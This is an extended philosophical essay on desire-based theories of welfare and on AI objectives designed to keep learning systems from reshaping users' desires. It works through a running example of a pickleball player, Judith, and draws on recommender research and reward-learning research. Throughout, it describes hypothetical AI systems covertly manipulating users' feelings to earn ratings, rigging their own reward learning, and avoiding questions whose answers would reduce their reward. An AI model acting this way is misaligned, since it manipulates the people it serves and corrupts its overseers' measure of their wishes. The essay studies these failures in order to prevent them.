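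His complaint could be that the change makes Judith's friend replaceable. Her stake in keeping him is 6 both before and after the change, so she would go to the same trouble to keep him. But suppose he dies and she makes a new friend, with the same weights. The original Judith's score falls from +2 to −2 (−4 for the friend she lost and +2 for the new one). The reshaped Judith scores 0 + 6, the same as before he died.

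If the two-weight theory is true and nothing else changes, the reshaped Judith is better off. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong must either explain it by something other than her welfare or reject the theory. Only the Frustration View avoids this conclusion, because on that view a machine that merely stopped her minding would not have lowered f.

A defender might appeal to the change's side effects, as in the case of the cherry pie. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives the same reply about people who avoid the dentist. Judith's other friends might notice how lightly she took the death and start to avoid her, which would frustrate her desire for their company. But this reply works only if the change frustrates other desires she has, and a thorough machine could reshape those too.

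### Her earlier desires

Judith may already object to becoming someone who could lose a friend without minding. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call a preference about which preferences to have a *meta-preference*, and distinguish it from a *preference-change preference*, which is about how one's preferences form. Judith might be glad to mind defeat less but still object if a chatbot brought this about while she thought they were only discussing the match. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A passing wish to be tougher would not justify weakening Judith's attachment to her friend.

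If a machine changes Judith against her wishes, it frustrates a desire, and a desire theorist can count that as a harm. Heathwood defends a theory that requires *concurrence*: getting something benefits a person only if she still wants it when she gets it. This explains why people gain nothing from things that they stop wanting as soon as they have them. If frustration also requires concurrence, frustrating Judith's wish not to change can harm her only while she still has that wish. A machine that removed the wish along with f would leave no frustrated desire. On this theory, a slow change that she notices and resents is worse for her than a quick and complete one.

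A theorist could drop concurrence and let past desires count. But then Judith's wish at age eight to live in a lighthouse would count too, and few people think she is worse off every year for living in a flat. Even if past desires count, later gains can outweigh their frustration. If frustrating Judith's wish not to change lowers her welfare by 10 once, and the reshaped friendship raises it by 4 a year, she is better off overall within three years.

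### How the change came about

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable to introduce what philosophers now call *adaptive preferences*, desires that have adjusted to what is available. He contrasted the fox with people who knowingly shape their desires to fit what they can get, which he called *character planning*. Elster thought the fox's kind of change undermines autonomy but character planning does not.

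Suppose the fox's desire for the grapes has an s of 3 and an f of 3. He scores −3 if he wants them and goes without, 0 if he stops wanting them, and +3 if he gets them. He would also score +3 if he came to want, just as strongly, not to eat them. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, explains that if satisfying desires is all that matters, changing the desire to fit the world should be as good as changing the world to fit the desire. Elster insists that the fox would have done better with the grapes. Lowering f is consistent with that judgement, because even a fox who doesn't mind missing the grapes he wants scores 0, which is 3 less than if he ate them. Giving him an equally strong new desire that is certain to be satisfied conflicts with it, because he would then score as much as if he had eaten the grapes.

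Elster never settled what makes character planning different from the fox's change, according to Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. Colburn considers three answers and finds a problem with each:

- The fox's change has causes, but so does character planning.
- The fox is unaware of the process, but most desires form that way, including hunger, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy.
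- A planner's higher preferences shape her lower ones, but her higher preferences may themselves come from brainwashing.

Colburn's own account starts from autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Influence undermines autonomy when it is *covert*, meaning that what explains a person's attitude would stop explaining it if she knew about it. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People leave their seats wanting ice cream and think they want it for the taste. If someone told them about the frames, they would either find their own reasons to buy some or treat the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone would no longer explain a sincere preference.

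Suppose a chatbot has learned that consoling messages earn it better ratings, and over a season those messages lower Judith's f. She thinks she has simply grown up. On Colburn's account, the influence was covert if the messages could not have worked in the same way had she known from the start why she was getting them. Otherwise, she overlooked an influence that was open to view. Researchers could investigate this by telling half of a chatbot's users at the outset how it chooses its messages.

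Openness may not be enough for independence. Colburn claims only that independence requires freedom from covert influence, and leaves open whether it requires anything else. In a note to *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, he mentions David Zimmerman's worry about *self-abnegation*, in which people with terribly narrow options deliberately get rid of the desires that make them unhappy. They know what they are doing, yet this is much more troubling than ordinary character planning. In another note, Colburn allows for the reverse case, in which a person who has failed to change herself openly goes to an expert in covert methods. She chose to submit to these methods even though they are hidden from her.

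All this may show that the machine wronged Judith, but not that it left her worse off. Heathwood distinguishes the two with the example of a Flowbee, a haircutting attachment for a vacuum cleaner, that he imagines wanting only because of late-night advertisements. He thinks the Flowbee benefits him if he is glad when it arrives and stays glad. He can make sense of calling a desire "inauthentic" only if that means it conflicts with many of the person's other desires.

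Deception can be bad for Judith even on a desire theory of welfare. Fehige and Wessels, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, argue that people want, for its own sake, not to have false beliefs, so a false belief can be part of a harm as well as cause one. If the machine lowered her f by telling her falsely that her friend had never liked her, the lie itself would count against her welfare.

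### Goods other than welfare

Heathwood replies to many objections by distinguishing welfare from other ways of judging a life, such as how much virtue, dignity or achievement it contains. In John Rawls's example, a man wants only to count blades of grass, and does so all day. Heathwood thinks the man's life lacks excellence but that he is well off, so making him stop might harm him.

The reshaped Judith could likewise be well off but a worse friend. This answer fits Pruss's objection, since he criticizes the quality of her friendship and never claims that her welfare would be lower. It also explains why we might not wish the change on someone we love. As Heathwood points out, we want the people we love to be good and do worthwhile things, in addition to being well off.

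Judith's friend may want her to miss him when he is gone, and some desire theorists would say her indifference harms him even though he will never know about it. A machine that counted only Judith's welfare would leave out this possible harm.

If the loss is of something other than welfare, a machine built only to increase welfare has no reason to avoid causing it. Its designers would have to give it other aims or forbid it to reshape people's attachments.

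Some readers will suspect that Heathwood has made welfare so narrow that no example could count against his theory. He answers that welfare still gives people reasons to act, and accepts that the grass counter has a reason to keep counting. By the same reasoning, Judith has some reason to want a machine to remove her vulnerability, even if other reasons outweigh it. Anyone who thinks she has no such reason has grounds to suspect a flaw in the theory of welfare.

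### Repairs to the theory

Tully argues in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* that no version of the desire theory is acceptable, because people with depression can lack the desires that the theory relies on. Mark Spaid has also raised this objection, and Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, describes it as the claim that desire theories imply that severe depression does not reduce well-being. A machine could reduce Judith's frustrations by making her lose interest in everything, and a theory with this implication would treat the result as harmless. But Pruss's reshaped person has plenty of desires and enjoys satisfying them, so the objection applies only to machines that protect people from frustration by making them want less.

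The best-known repair restricts the theory to desires that a fully informed person would have. This would exclude changes that depend on false beliefs, but a machine can also lower f by telling the truth. If it tells Judith that hardly anyone remembers who played for the county ten years ago, she may mind missing out less, and a fully informed Judith might never have minded much. The repair also assumes that we know which conditions reveal a person's real preferences. Franklin and colleagues point out that preferring calm, full information and plenty of time is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional.

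Derek Parfit's addiction case, from 1984, suggests another repair. In it, a drug gives no pleasure and does no damage, but makes people want it strongly every day, and they always have enough of it. If the desire has an s of 3 each day, ten years of addiction add nearly 11,000 to a person's lifetime score. A theorist can avoid this by counting only *global desires*, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people's global desire would be to live without the drug, however reliably they could get it.

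This repair also partly helps with the friendship case. If Judith had to choose between two whole lives today, she might choose the one in which her friend's death would hurt her. After the machine had changed her, she might choose the other. A theorist would need a further rule to decide which choice counts. The obvious rule is that the earlier choice always counts, but it would override people's later choices even when they had learned better.

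Another reply to the addiction case is that only wanting in the experiential sense matters to welfare, a view Heathwood (2019) defends in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*. The addict may be disposed to get the drug without finding it appealing, and if so, getting it does him no good. This reply doesn't apply to the reshaped Judith, because her friend's company attracts her more than ever.

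*Stability-adjusted desire theories* average a desire's strength over the whole time a person has it, and give extra weight to desires that last longer. They are meant to explain why finishing a book after years of work matters more than shouting at another driver in a fit of road rage. They assign one strength to each desire, but the same averaging could apply to f. Suppose Judith's f has been 4 for ten years when the machine lowers it to 0, and her friend dies some time later. The table leaves out the extra weight for duration.

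| Time between the change and his death | Average f |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6 |
| 10 years | 2 |
| 30 years | 1 |

Averaging therefore removes most of the gain from a sudden change, but a machine that can wait still gains. Averaging also gives the wrong result for welcome changes. If someone had a spider phobia with an f of 5 for ten years and a therapist cured it a year ago, meeting a spider would still count as a harm of about 4.5, even though she no longer minds.

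Perhaps f should depend on what the person has lost. It would be large for a friend's death and small for a pickleball defeat, whatever weights the person actually had. Judith would then lose 4 when her friend died, even if she felt nothing. This matches Pruss's judgement about the case but gives up much of what made desire theories attractive, since things could now harm people who don't care about them. Heathwood resists a similar proposal about benefits. He imagines enjoying the piped music in a dentist's waiting room while his twin enjoys Mozart through headphones. They want their music equally strongly, and he sees no reason to think either is worse off, even if Mozart is more worth wanting.

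A less drastic answer is that Judith may not be getting what she wants. If she wants the best kind of friendship, and Pruss is right that it requires vulnerability, then the machine prevents her from having it by setting her f to 0. She loses the 6 that she seems to be gaining, even while her friend is alive and loyal and she notices nothing wrong. This seems the best reply a desire theorist can give, because it leaves the theory unchanged and counts the loss as part of Judith's own welfare. But it applies only to people who want that kind of friendship, and only until a machine changes that desire too.

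### Phobias, grief and Stoic training

People often reduce their own frustration weights, or pay others to help, and usually nobody objects. The table compares some typical cases.

| | Did the person choose it beforehand? | Does it work through reasons? | Who stands to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a phobia | Yes | Partly | The patient |
| Recovering from grief | No | Partly | The mourner |
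| Stoic or Buddhist training | Yes | Largely | The student |
| Hidden frames in a film | No | No | The cinema |
| A chatbot trained on ratings | Usually not | Sometimes | The developer, and perhaps the user |

Consent separates most of the acceptable cases from the others, but it isn't always necessary or always enough. Mourners don't choose to recover, and nobody thinks that their recovery wrongs them. A woman who asked a machine to make her stop minding her husband's cruelty would be consenting to the kind of self-abnegation that worries Zimmerman.

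A change can also be acceptable without working through reasons. A patient may lose her fear of spiders by getting used to them, without hearing any arguments. Franklin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who counts influence as manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The patient used that capacity when she decided to have the treatment. Her fear was also out of proportion to the danger, whereas the original Judith's f of 4 for her friend's death is proportionate.

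Therapists are paid to change people, so benefiting from changing someone can't be wrong in itself. It becomes a problem when the benefit doesn't depend on whether the change is good for the person. For example, a chatbot that is rated a minute after it sends a consoling message is rewarded whether or not the message turns out to be good for the person.

Grief is the closest comparison to Pruss's example because the loss is the same. In the months after her friend's death, Judith still wishes he were alive but gradually minds less. This does not make her a bad friend, since she was vulnerable while he lived and his death hurt her. If she had recovered in a weekend, or before he died, people would wonder how much he had meant to her. The vulnerability Pruss values is therefore compatible with later recovery. A machine could comfort a mourner without protecting her from grief in advance.

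Stoic and Buddhist training challenges Pruss more, because it does offer protection in advance. Holton thinks the wish that guides these traditions, to have desires that fit the world, can be perfectly rational. "But the fox is no Buddhist," he adds, since a process that the fox knows nothing about changes what he wants. According to an epigraph to the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, the difference is instead that the fox has only deceived himself about the grapes, while a good Buddhist would have seen through desire itself.

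A commenter on Pruss's post suggests that a Buddhist would reverse his judgement about vulnerability. The Buddhist would say that having desires leaves a person open to suffering even when all of them are satisfied, and that wellbeing requires being invulnerable to suffering. This view does not support the algorithm, which tells people to multiply their desires. Someone persuaded by Pruss could say that successful Stoics also lose something in their friendships, but that they may accept the loss because they chose it for reasons they can state.

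Training of this kind has limits. Elster argues that people can reach some states only as by-products of doing something else, and Holton gives the example of the Dadaists, who could not become spontaneous by trying. Not minding defeat may be similar, because a player who keeps checking whether she minds is still thinking about the defeat. Judith could then have a good reason to ask a therapist, or even a machine, to do what she cannot do by effort, which would be very different from a machine deciding for her.

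### Approval after the change

Suppose the chatbot lowers Judith's f without asking her, and she finds out a year later. She is glad. She sleeps well after defeats, plays as often as before and would not want her old f back.

The case for accepting her verdict is strong. It is her life, and unlike her earlier self, she has experienced both ways of living it. She used to mind defeat so much because of an upbringing she didn't choose, so that attitude has no special claim to be her own. Overruling her means telling a contented, well-informed adult that she is wrong about her life, on the authority of her earlier self. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many adaptive preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He uses the agent's own endorsement to distinguish these from the irrational ones.

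But the chatbot may have produced Judith's approval along with the change. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman grows up to believe that she should obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. On reflection she sides with obedience, but she was brought up to do so. Judith's approval would be no better as evidence if the chatbot had also changed the standards she uses to judge what it did.

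How much Judith's approval should count depends on how likely she would have been to approve of a bad change. Suppose 95% of people would approve of a change that was good for them. If the method would also lead 95% to approve of a bad one, her approval is no evidence that the change was good, and an observer who began with a 50% probability that it was good should keep that estimate. If only 30% would approve of a bad change, her approval raises the probability to 76%.

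A lower f would stop people complaining whether or not they approved of it, so a lack of complaints doesn't show approval. On Colburn's account, people endorse something if they would judge it valuable on reflection. Judith could be untroubled by her friend's death and still judge, on reflection, that she used to be a better friend.

Even sincere approval may not show that a person is as well off as she could have been. Judith prefers her life now to her life before, but she never had the chance to compare it with the life she would have had if a machine had coached her instead of consoling her, and that life might have been better still.

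Some approvals should count even though the change itself helped to produce them. A patient is glad to be rid of her phobia partly because of the treatment, and people who learn to read come to value reading. The patient's case is easy because she wanted the change beforehand and is glad of it afterwards, but Judith's is hard if she would have refused the change.

She could check a reversible change. If her f for defeat were restored to its old level for a month and she then asked to have it lowered again, the request would come from someone who had her old weights and knew what the new ones were like. She could not check a change to how she feels about losing her friend as thoroughly. She could find out what it is like not to fear losing him, but she could find out what it is like to lose him without grief only if he died. By then she could not choose to have been vulnerable while he was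 alive. For a change like that, what she says beforehand should count for more than how contented she is afterwards.

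## Ways to keep a learner from reshaping desires

If what Judith says before a change should count for more than her contentment afterwards, designers could build that priority into the machine's objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose desires can change. One is the real-time objective, which rewards the machine for talking Judith out of minding. The objectives differ mainly in which cognitive state θ, and so which set of desires, is used to score each step.

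### Which self keeps the score

In the county team example, Judith starts with an s of 5, an f of 5 and a 0.5 chance of a place. Coaching raises her chance to 0.7 and costs 1.5, while persuasion lowers f to 1 and costs 0.3. The table applies each objective to a single season, assuming that she bears the costs and that her weights would not have changed without the machine. The last column gives Carroll and colleagues' results for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life.

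| Objective | State that scores step t | What the machine does to Judith | What the machine does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | θ at step t | Persuades her | Leaves him alone |
| Final | θ at the end | Persuades her | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial | θ at the start | Coaches her | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts | θ as it would have been at step t without the machine | Coaches her | Encourages him |
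| Constrained | θ at step t, but the machine may not alter how θ develops | Coaches her, if coaching leaves her desires alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | θ at step t, and later steps don't count | Depends on the length of a step | Encourages him |
| Privileged | One θ that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Every-self rule | Every θ the person could reach, each in turn | Nothing | Leaves him alone |

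The *initial objective* removes the incentive to persuade Judith, but not every incentive to change a person's desires. By her original weights, coaching is worth 0.5 after costs and persuasion is worth −0.3, because persuasion leaves her disappointment just as bad by those weights. A machine can still gain by changing a person's desires if the change brings about something their earlier self wanted. This happens with Derek, whose later hatred of writing counts for nothing under this objective.

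Another of the paper's examples is closer to Judith's case. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, a shortfall he scores at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A machine can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. That is perfect by his initial standard, but worth −5 by his new one, which includes the anxiety. Similarly, suppose raising Judith's f from 5 to 9 would make her practise hard enough to lift her chance of a place to 0.6. By her original weights, the gain is 0.1 × 10, or 1. By her new weights, the desire is worth (0.6 × 5) − (0.4 × 9), or −0.6, so the machine has left her worse off than when it started.

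The initial objective can also cause *lock-in*, holding people to the desires they had when the machine learned them. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories at that point, the machine will keep showing him more, and if he loses interest it will win him back. Learning his desires again every few months may not help, because if the machine has kept him a believer, he will ask for more of the same. Judith might naturally become less bothered by defeat as she gets older. If calmer players practise less, a machine that still scores her by the weights she had when she was young has an incentive to keep her from becoming calmer.

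The *final objective* scores everything that happened by the desires the person has at the end. Its rationale is that people judge better in hindsight, but it gives a machine even more freedom than the real-time objective does. Over ten seasons, a machine could leave Judith to dread every selection day, persuade her on the last evening and score all ten seasons with an f of 1. It would total 20 − 0.3 = 19.7, compared with 5 for coaching her every season. The machine stops encouraging Derek just before the end, presumably so that he recovers his ambition in time to approve of a career he hated. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this objective, because annotators judge a reply after it may have swayed them.

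The *natural-shifts objective* avoids holding people to their old desires. It scores each step by the desires the person would have had without the machine, weighted by how likely each was:

score for step t = sum over θ of P(θ at step t if the machine does nothing) × R(step t, scored by θ)

If Judith had an even chance of mellowing to an f of 3 by herself, the machine would use an average f of 4. Coaching would then be worth 0.2 × 9 − 1.5, or 0.3, and persuasion would still be worth −0.3. However, under this objective the machine gets no credit for improving on the natural course of events, so it would have no reason to help Judith with her dread of selection day, even if she asked. The approach also does not help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone.

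The *constrained objective* keeps real-time scoring but allows only policies under which the person's desires develop with exactly the same probabilities as they would if the machine did nothing. This rules out persuasion, and probably coaching too. Franklin and colleagues note that people on average prefer activities that come more easily to them, so a player who improves may well come to care more about her sport. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only policy that meets the condition.

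The *myopic objective* counts only the present step, scored by present desires. If a step is a day, it counts the drawbacks of coaching and persuasion but none of the benefits, so the machine does neither. If a step is a whole season, scored by the weights Judith had at its start, the machine coaches her. If she rates each conversation as it ends, a consoling talk can raise the machine's score within the step. It is often hard to tell whether a real system is myopic.

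With the *privileged objective*, a designer picks one cognitive state as the correct standard. The designer might decide, for example, that a wise player would have an f of 1. By those weights, doing nothing for Judith scores 2, while coaching and persuasion each score 1.7. The machine would therefore do nothing for Judith even if she were miserable, because it was built on the assumption that she was not very miserable. Other designers would pick the desires a person would have if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can get people into such a state to find out what those desires are.

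### When every self must agree

The last objective in the table is a proposal of their own. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

expected total scored by θ, under the policy ≥ expected total scored by θ, if the machine does nothing

The condition must hold for every reachable θ. From the policies that pass, the designer picks one for which any other passing policy that is better for one self is worse for another. Derek is safe under this rule because the disillusioned poet he could become would object.

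Judith is safe too, but she gets no coaching. Coaching is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1.5 = 0.5 to the Judith with an f of 5, but 0.2 × 6 − 1.5 = −0.3 to the Judith with an f of 1. The Judith with an f of 1 vetoes the coaching, even though she will exist only if the machine persuades her. If designers removed the machine's power to persuade Judith, she could not become that self, and the coaching could go ahead. Limiting what a system can do may therefore make it more useful under this rule.

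The rule also protects less against persuasion than it appears to. Each self applies its own f to both courses of action, so neither sees any benefit or harm in the change of f itself. They reject persuasion only because it carries a penalty of 0.3. Without that penalty, both would be indifferent and the rule would allow it. Charlie's case shows the same weakness. The rule allows the machine to make him anxious, because each of his selves would like him to drink more and counts the same anxiety whether or not the machine acts. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

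They see the rule's caution as its main drawback, since doing nothing is often the only policy it allows. In such cases, they suggest that developers ask whether to build the system at all.

### Penalising the shift

Designers can also keep the real-time objective and add a penalty for changing people's preferences. In the 2022 simulations of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues used two *safe shifts*, preference changes that they trusted not to be especially harmful: no change at all, and the change that random recommendations would produce. They then retrained the long-term recommender to maximise the sum of three scores for the chosen items, one based on the user's current preferences and the other two on the preferences that each safe shift would produce.

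| Preferences that score the chosen items | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Engagement fell by about 30%, but users now chose items that their earlier selves would have valued. This recommender was trained directly on the simulated users. Real developers could not safely experiment on people like this, so the researchers also trained a recommender on a model of users learned only from records of what past users saw and chose. The penalised version again did far better, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum as 7.17, but still ranked the two correctly. Building that model required assuming a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and real people's preferences probably change in more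 complicated ways than the simulated users' did.

The penalty would protect Judith less well. Suppose the machine adds up her score for the season using her current, initial and natural weights in turn, and subtracts the costs each time.

| What the machine does | Current weights | Initial weights | Natural weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches her | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Persuades her | 1.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
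| Both | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

With the penalty, the machine coaches Judith again, but it also persuades her. A user whose tastes shift starts choosing different items, which score low by her old tastes. But Judith gets into the team exactly as often after her f has fallen, so persuasion lowers her score by the old weights only by its fixed deduction of 0.3. Without that deduction, persuasion would raise the total score however heavily the designer weighted the two safe scores, unless the designer removed the score by current weights completely. The objective would then be a mixture of the initial and natural-shifts objectives, with the faults of both.

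### Leaving desires out of the calculation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to reshape desires without saying which desires are good. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate interference. Their agent still pursues its goal but gets no credit for any benefit that comes through the delicate part.

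In one illustration, a robot must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a *path-specific objective* calculates what each action would earn if the person stayed on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

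For Judith, the delicate part is her two weights. The calculation is

value of an action = expected reward if the machine takes the action but her weights develop as they would under a default action

Under a path-specific objective, coaching Judith is worth 0.5 and persuasion −0.3, the same as under the initial objective. The two objectives differ when her desires affect her behaviour. A machine with the initial objective could gain by frightening Judith into practising. With a path-specific objective it would gain nothing from this, because the amount she practises is also calculated using the weights she would have had anyway.

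The designer has to choose the default. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the most principled choice is to simulate a trustworthy policy and see how the person's desires would develop under it. If that is too hard, the designer can use a rule of thumb about how desires usually change, or hold them fixed at their present values. If they are fixed anew at each decision, the machine adapts to accidental changes in them. If a careless remark lowered Judith's f to 1, the machine would value next season's coaching at 1.2, less than its cost, and stop coaching her, much as the robot uses the path once it happens to be clear.

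A learner with no incentive to change desires may still change them unintentionally. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning it can withstand behaviour that isn't aimed at it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. All three choices of default slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

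Frustration weights may not be stable in this sense, because ordinary kindness after a defeat may lower f regardless of who offers it or why. Removing the incentive could at best remove the effect of training an assistant on users' ratings. Any effect of simply having an assistant would remain, and the imagined trial of prize draws would measure that separately. Farquhar and colleagues regard proving stability as an open problem. They also say that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the effects their objective needs, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions.

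### Learning that the machine cannot steer

A machine that keeps asking Judith how much she minds defeat might influence her answers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study machines that learn a reward function while acting on it. Their running example is a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor and will decide by asking one parent. Success as a banker is worth 10 to a child who has settled on banking, while success as a doctor is worth 1 to a child who has settled on medicine.

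If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask. A learning process is *riggable* if the learner's actions can change the reward function it expects to end up with, and *unriggable* otherwise. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost it a point whichever career was right, since 10 − 1 is still better than 1.

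Riggable learners can also avoid finding things out. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", and the learner could predict this. As long as it asked neither, its official reward function remained an even mixture of the two careers. It therefore never asked and went straight for the banker's money, which earned 4.9 by the mixture but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. A machine that served Judith could similarly put off a survey that would show she still minded.

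A machine can still have a reason to manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and it gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But the machine will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

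Something similar could happen to Judith. Suppose team selection is a coin toss, and the machine uses the f she reports after she hears the result. Left alone, she would report 5 after missing out and 1 after getting in. If a conversation beforehand reversed these figures, the average would still be 3, but the expected harm in the machine's score would fall from 2.5 to 0.5, because f counts only when she misses out.

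The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, so that what the machine learns depends only on facts it cannot affect. If the two parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals such a fact. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. For example, a machine told to maximise whatever reward function a person will write on a piece of paper in an hour could write the function itself. If it is told instead to maximise the function the person would have written had the machine never been switched on, it learns nothing by forging the paper.

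The machine can change Judith's f. When she reports an f of 1 after persuasion, her answer is true, so better surveys or more honest answers would not make the learning process uninfluenceable. The designer has to make the machine learn a value it cannot change, which could be the f she had before the machine arrived or the f she would have had without it. The first choice gives the initial objective, which can lock her into her earlier f. The second gives the natural-shifts objective, which cannot credit the machine for any help she wants with changing herself.

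Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it is running will "almost certainly be riggable". The more freely Judith can correct the machine as she changes her mind, the more the machine can gain by influencing what she wants.

### What caution about the split achieves

A machine can learn only the stake, s + f, from ordinary choices. Designers might hope that a machine unsure how the stake divides into s and f would leave desires alone. Suppose it acts only if acting would be at least as good as doing nothing under every possible split. For a desire with a stake of 6 and a chance q of satisfaction, the consequences of this rule follow from the desire's expected value, V = qs − (1 − q)f, where f = 6 − s.

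| Action | Value | When it is safe under every split |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance by Δ | 6Δ | Always |
| Add the desire | s − 6(1 − q) | Only if satisfaction is certain |
| Remove the desire | 6(1 − q) − s | Only if frustration is certain |
| Lower the stake from 6 to 4 without knowing which weight falls | From −2q to 2(1 − q) | Only if frustration is certain |
| Lower f alone by 2 | 2(1 − q) | Always |

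A machine with this kind of caution can still help people get what they already want, since it can ignore the split when it does only that. It would hardly ever plant a desire, because even with a 90% chance of satisfaction, the new desire could be worth anything from −0.6 to +5.4, depending on s. It would also avoid most attempts to make people care less, because a drop of 2 in the stake is a gain of 2(1 − q) if f fell but a loss of 2q if s fell.

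The last row shows the gap in this protection. If the machine predicts with confidence that its words will lower f and leave s unchanged, it calculates a gain under every split, so uncertainty about the weights does not restrain it. (If f starts below 2, the machine can lower it only to zero, which is still no loss.) Its designers might make this prediction possible by building in Pallies's distinction between attraction and aversion and specifying which messages reduce dread. The machine could also learn it from ratings of how people feel after defeats and how much they look forward to the next match.

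A machine that goes by the average outcome needs much less confidence. Let p be the probability it assigns to the whole drop of 2 having come from f, with the alternative that it all came from s. The expected value is

p × 2(1 − q) − (1 − p) × 2q = 2(p − q)

It therefore gains on average whenever p is greater than q. If Judith has only a 1 in 10 chance of getting what she wants, the machine needs to be just over 10% confident that it is lowering f. The machine would again have the most reason to change the people least likely to satisfy their desires.

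Caution works better when combined with the initial objective. If the machine judges by Judith's original weights, lowering f gains nothing in itself under any split, and the machine can still value its help from the stake alone. But it would have a reason to frighten her into practising, because that also looks worthwhile under every split by those weights.

### Asking people

Asking Judith could close part of the gap, depending on the question. Asking how badly she felt after missing the team helps to measure f. But whether she wants help to mind less is a preference about her own preferences, which can't be learned by measuring f.

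Reports of disappointment can be unreliable. Franklin and colleagues note that people do not always report their preferences honestly, and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. People also judge the same thing differently on its own than when they compare it with an alternative. Judith might rate missing the team 7 out of 10 for unpleasantness, but say, when asked to compare, that she would much rather have tried and missed out than never have cared. An estimate of f based on the rating would be larger than one based on the comparison.

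A machine that asks the questions can also choose when to ask them, such as just after a comforting conversation. It would be safer for someone else to ask, with fixed wording and at fixed times, and to put the same questions to people who don't use the machine. This would make the answers harder to distort, but it would not stop the machine from lowering a user's f, because she would then honestly report the lower figure.

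People may also exaggerate if they know how the machine uses their answers. Carroll and colleagues consider letting Bob raise the figure he gives for his objection to conspiracy theories until it outweighs anything he would gain as a believer. But the believer he could become could then raise his own figures in reply, and the two could keep doing this with no natural stopping point.

Preferences about preferences offer more direct protection. Carroll and colleagues use a model that can express such preferences only indirectly, and they suggest letting a person's reward function judge changes from one cognitive state to another. Suppose Judith objects to persuasion, and the designer gives the machine a single penalty of 10 for persuading her. Over n seasons, persuading her scores 2n − 0.3 − 10 on the real-time objective, while coaching her scores 0.5n. Persuasion scores higher from seven seasons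 on. A penalty of more than 1.5 in every season or an outright ban would prevent this. But if the machine uses her current view to set the penalty, it can also persuade her to drop the objection. The objection must be one she made beforehand, and she must be able to withdraw it without going through the machine.

Judith's first answer may not be very firm either. According to Franklin and colleagues, people settle conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, their company and how someone presents the issue. They also seem to want to be consistent, which is itself a preference about preferences. On the night she misses the team, Judith may ask the machine to stop her caring, and by the weekend she may be appalled that she asked. A waiting period would help. So would asking about particular changes, since she may want less dread on selection day without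 wanting to be less attached to her friends.

The form of the question can also favour one answer. Franklin and colleagues describe audits for *sludge*, which includes making a choice needlessly slow or complicated. An auditor could check whether Judith can refuse the machine's help with her feelings as easily as she can accept it.

### Rules that fit a role

These remedies all try to find the right preferences to satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes giving up that aim and holding AI systems to standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A coaching assistant might be free to improve Judith's game, tell her the truth about her chances and comfort her when she isn't picked for the team, but not to try to make her care less unless she asks. An assistant that treats phobias would have different rules.

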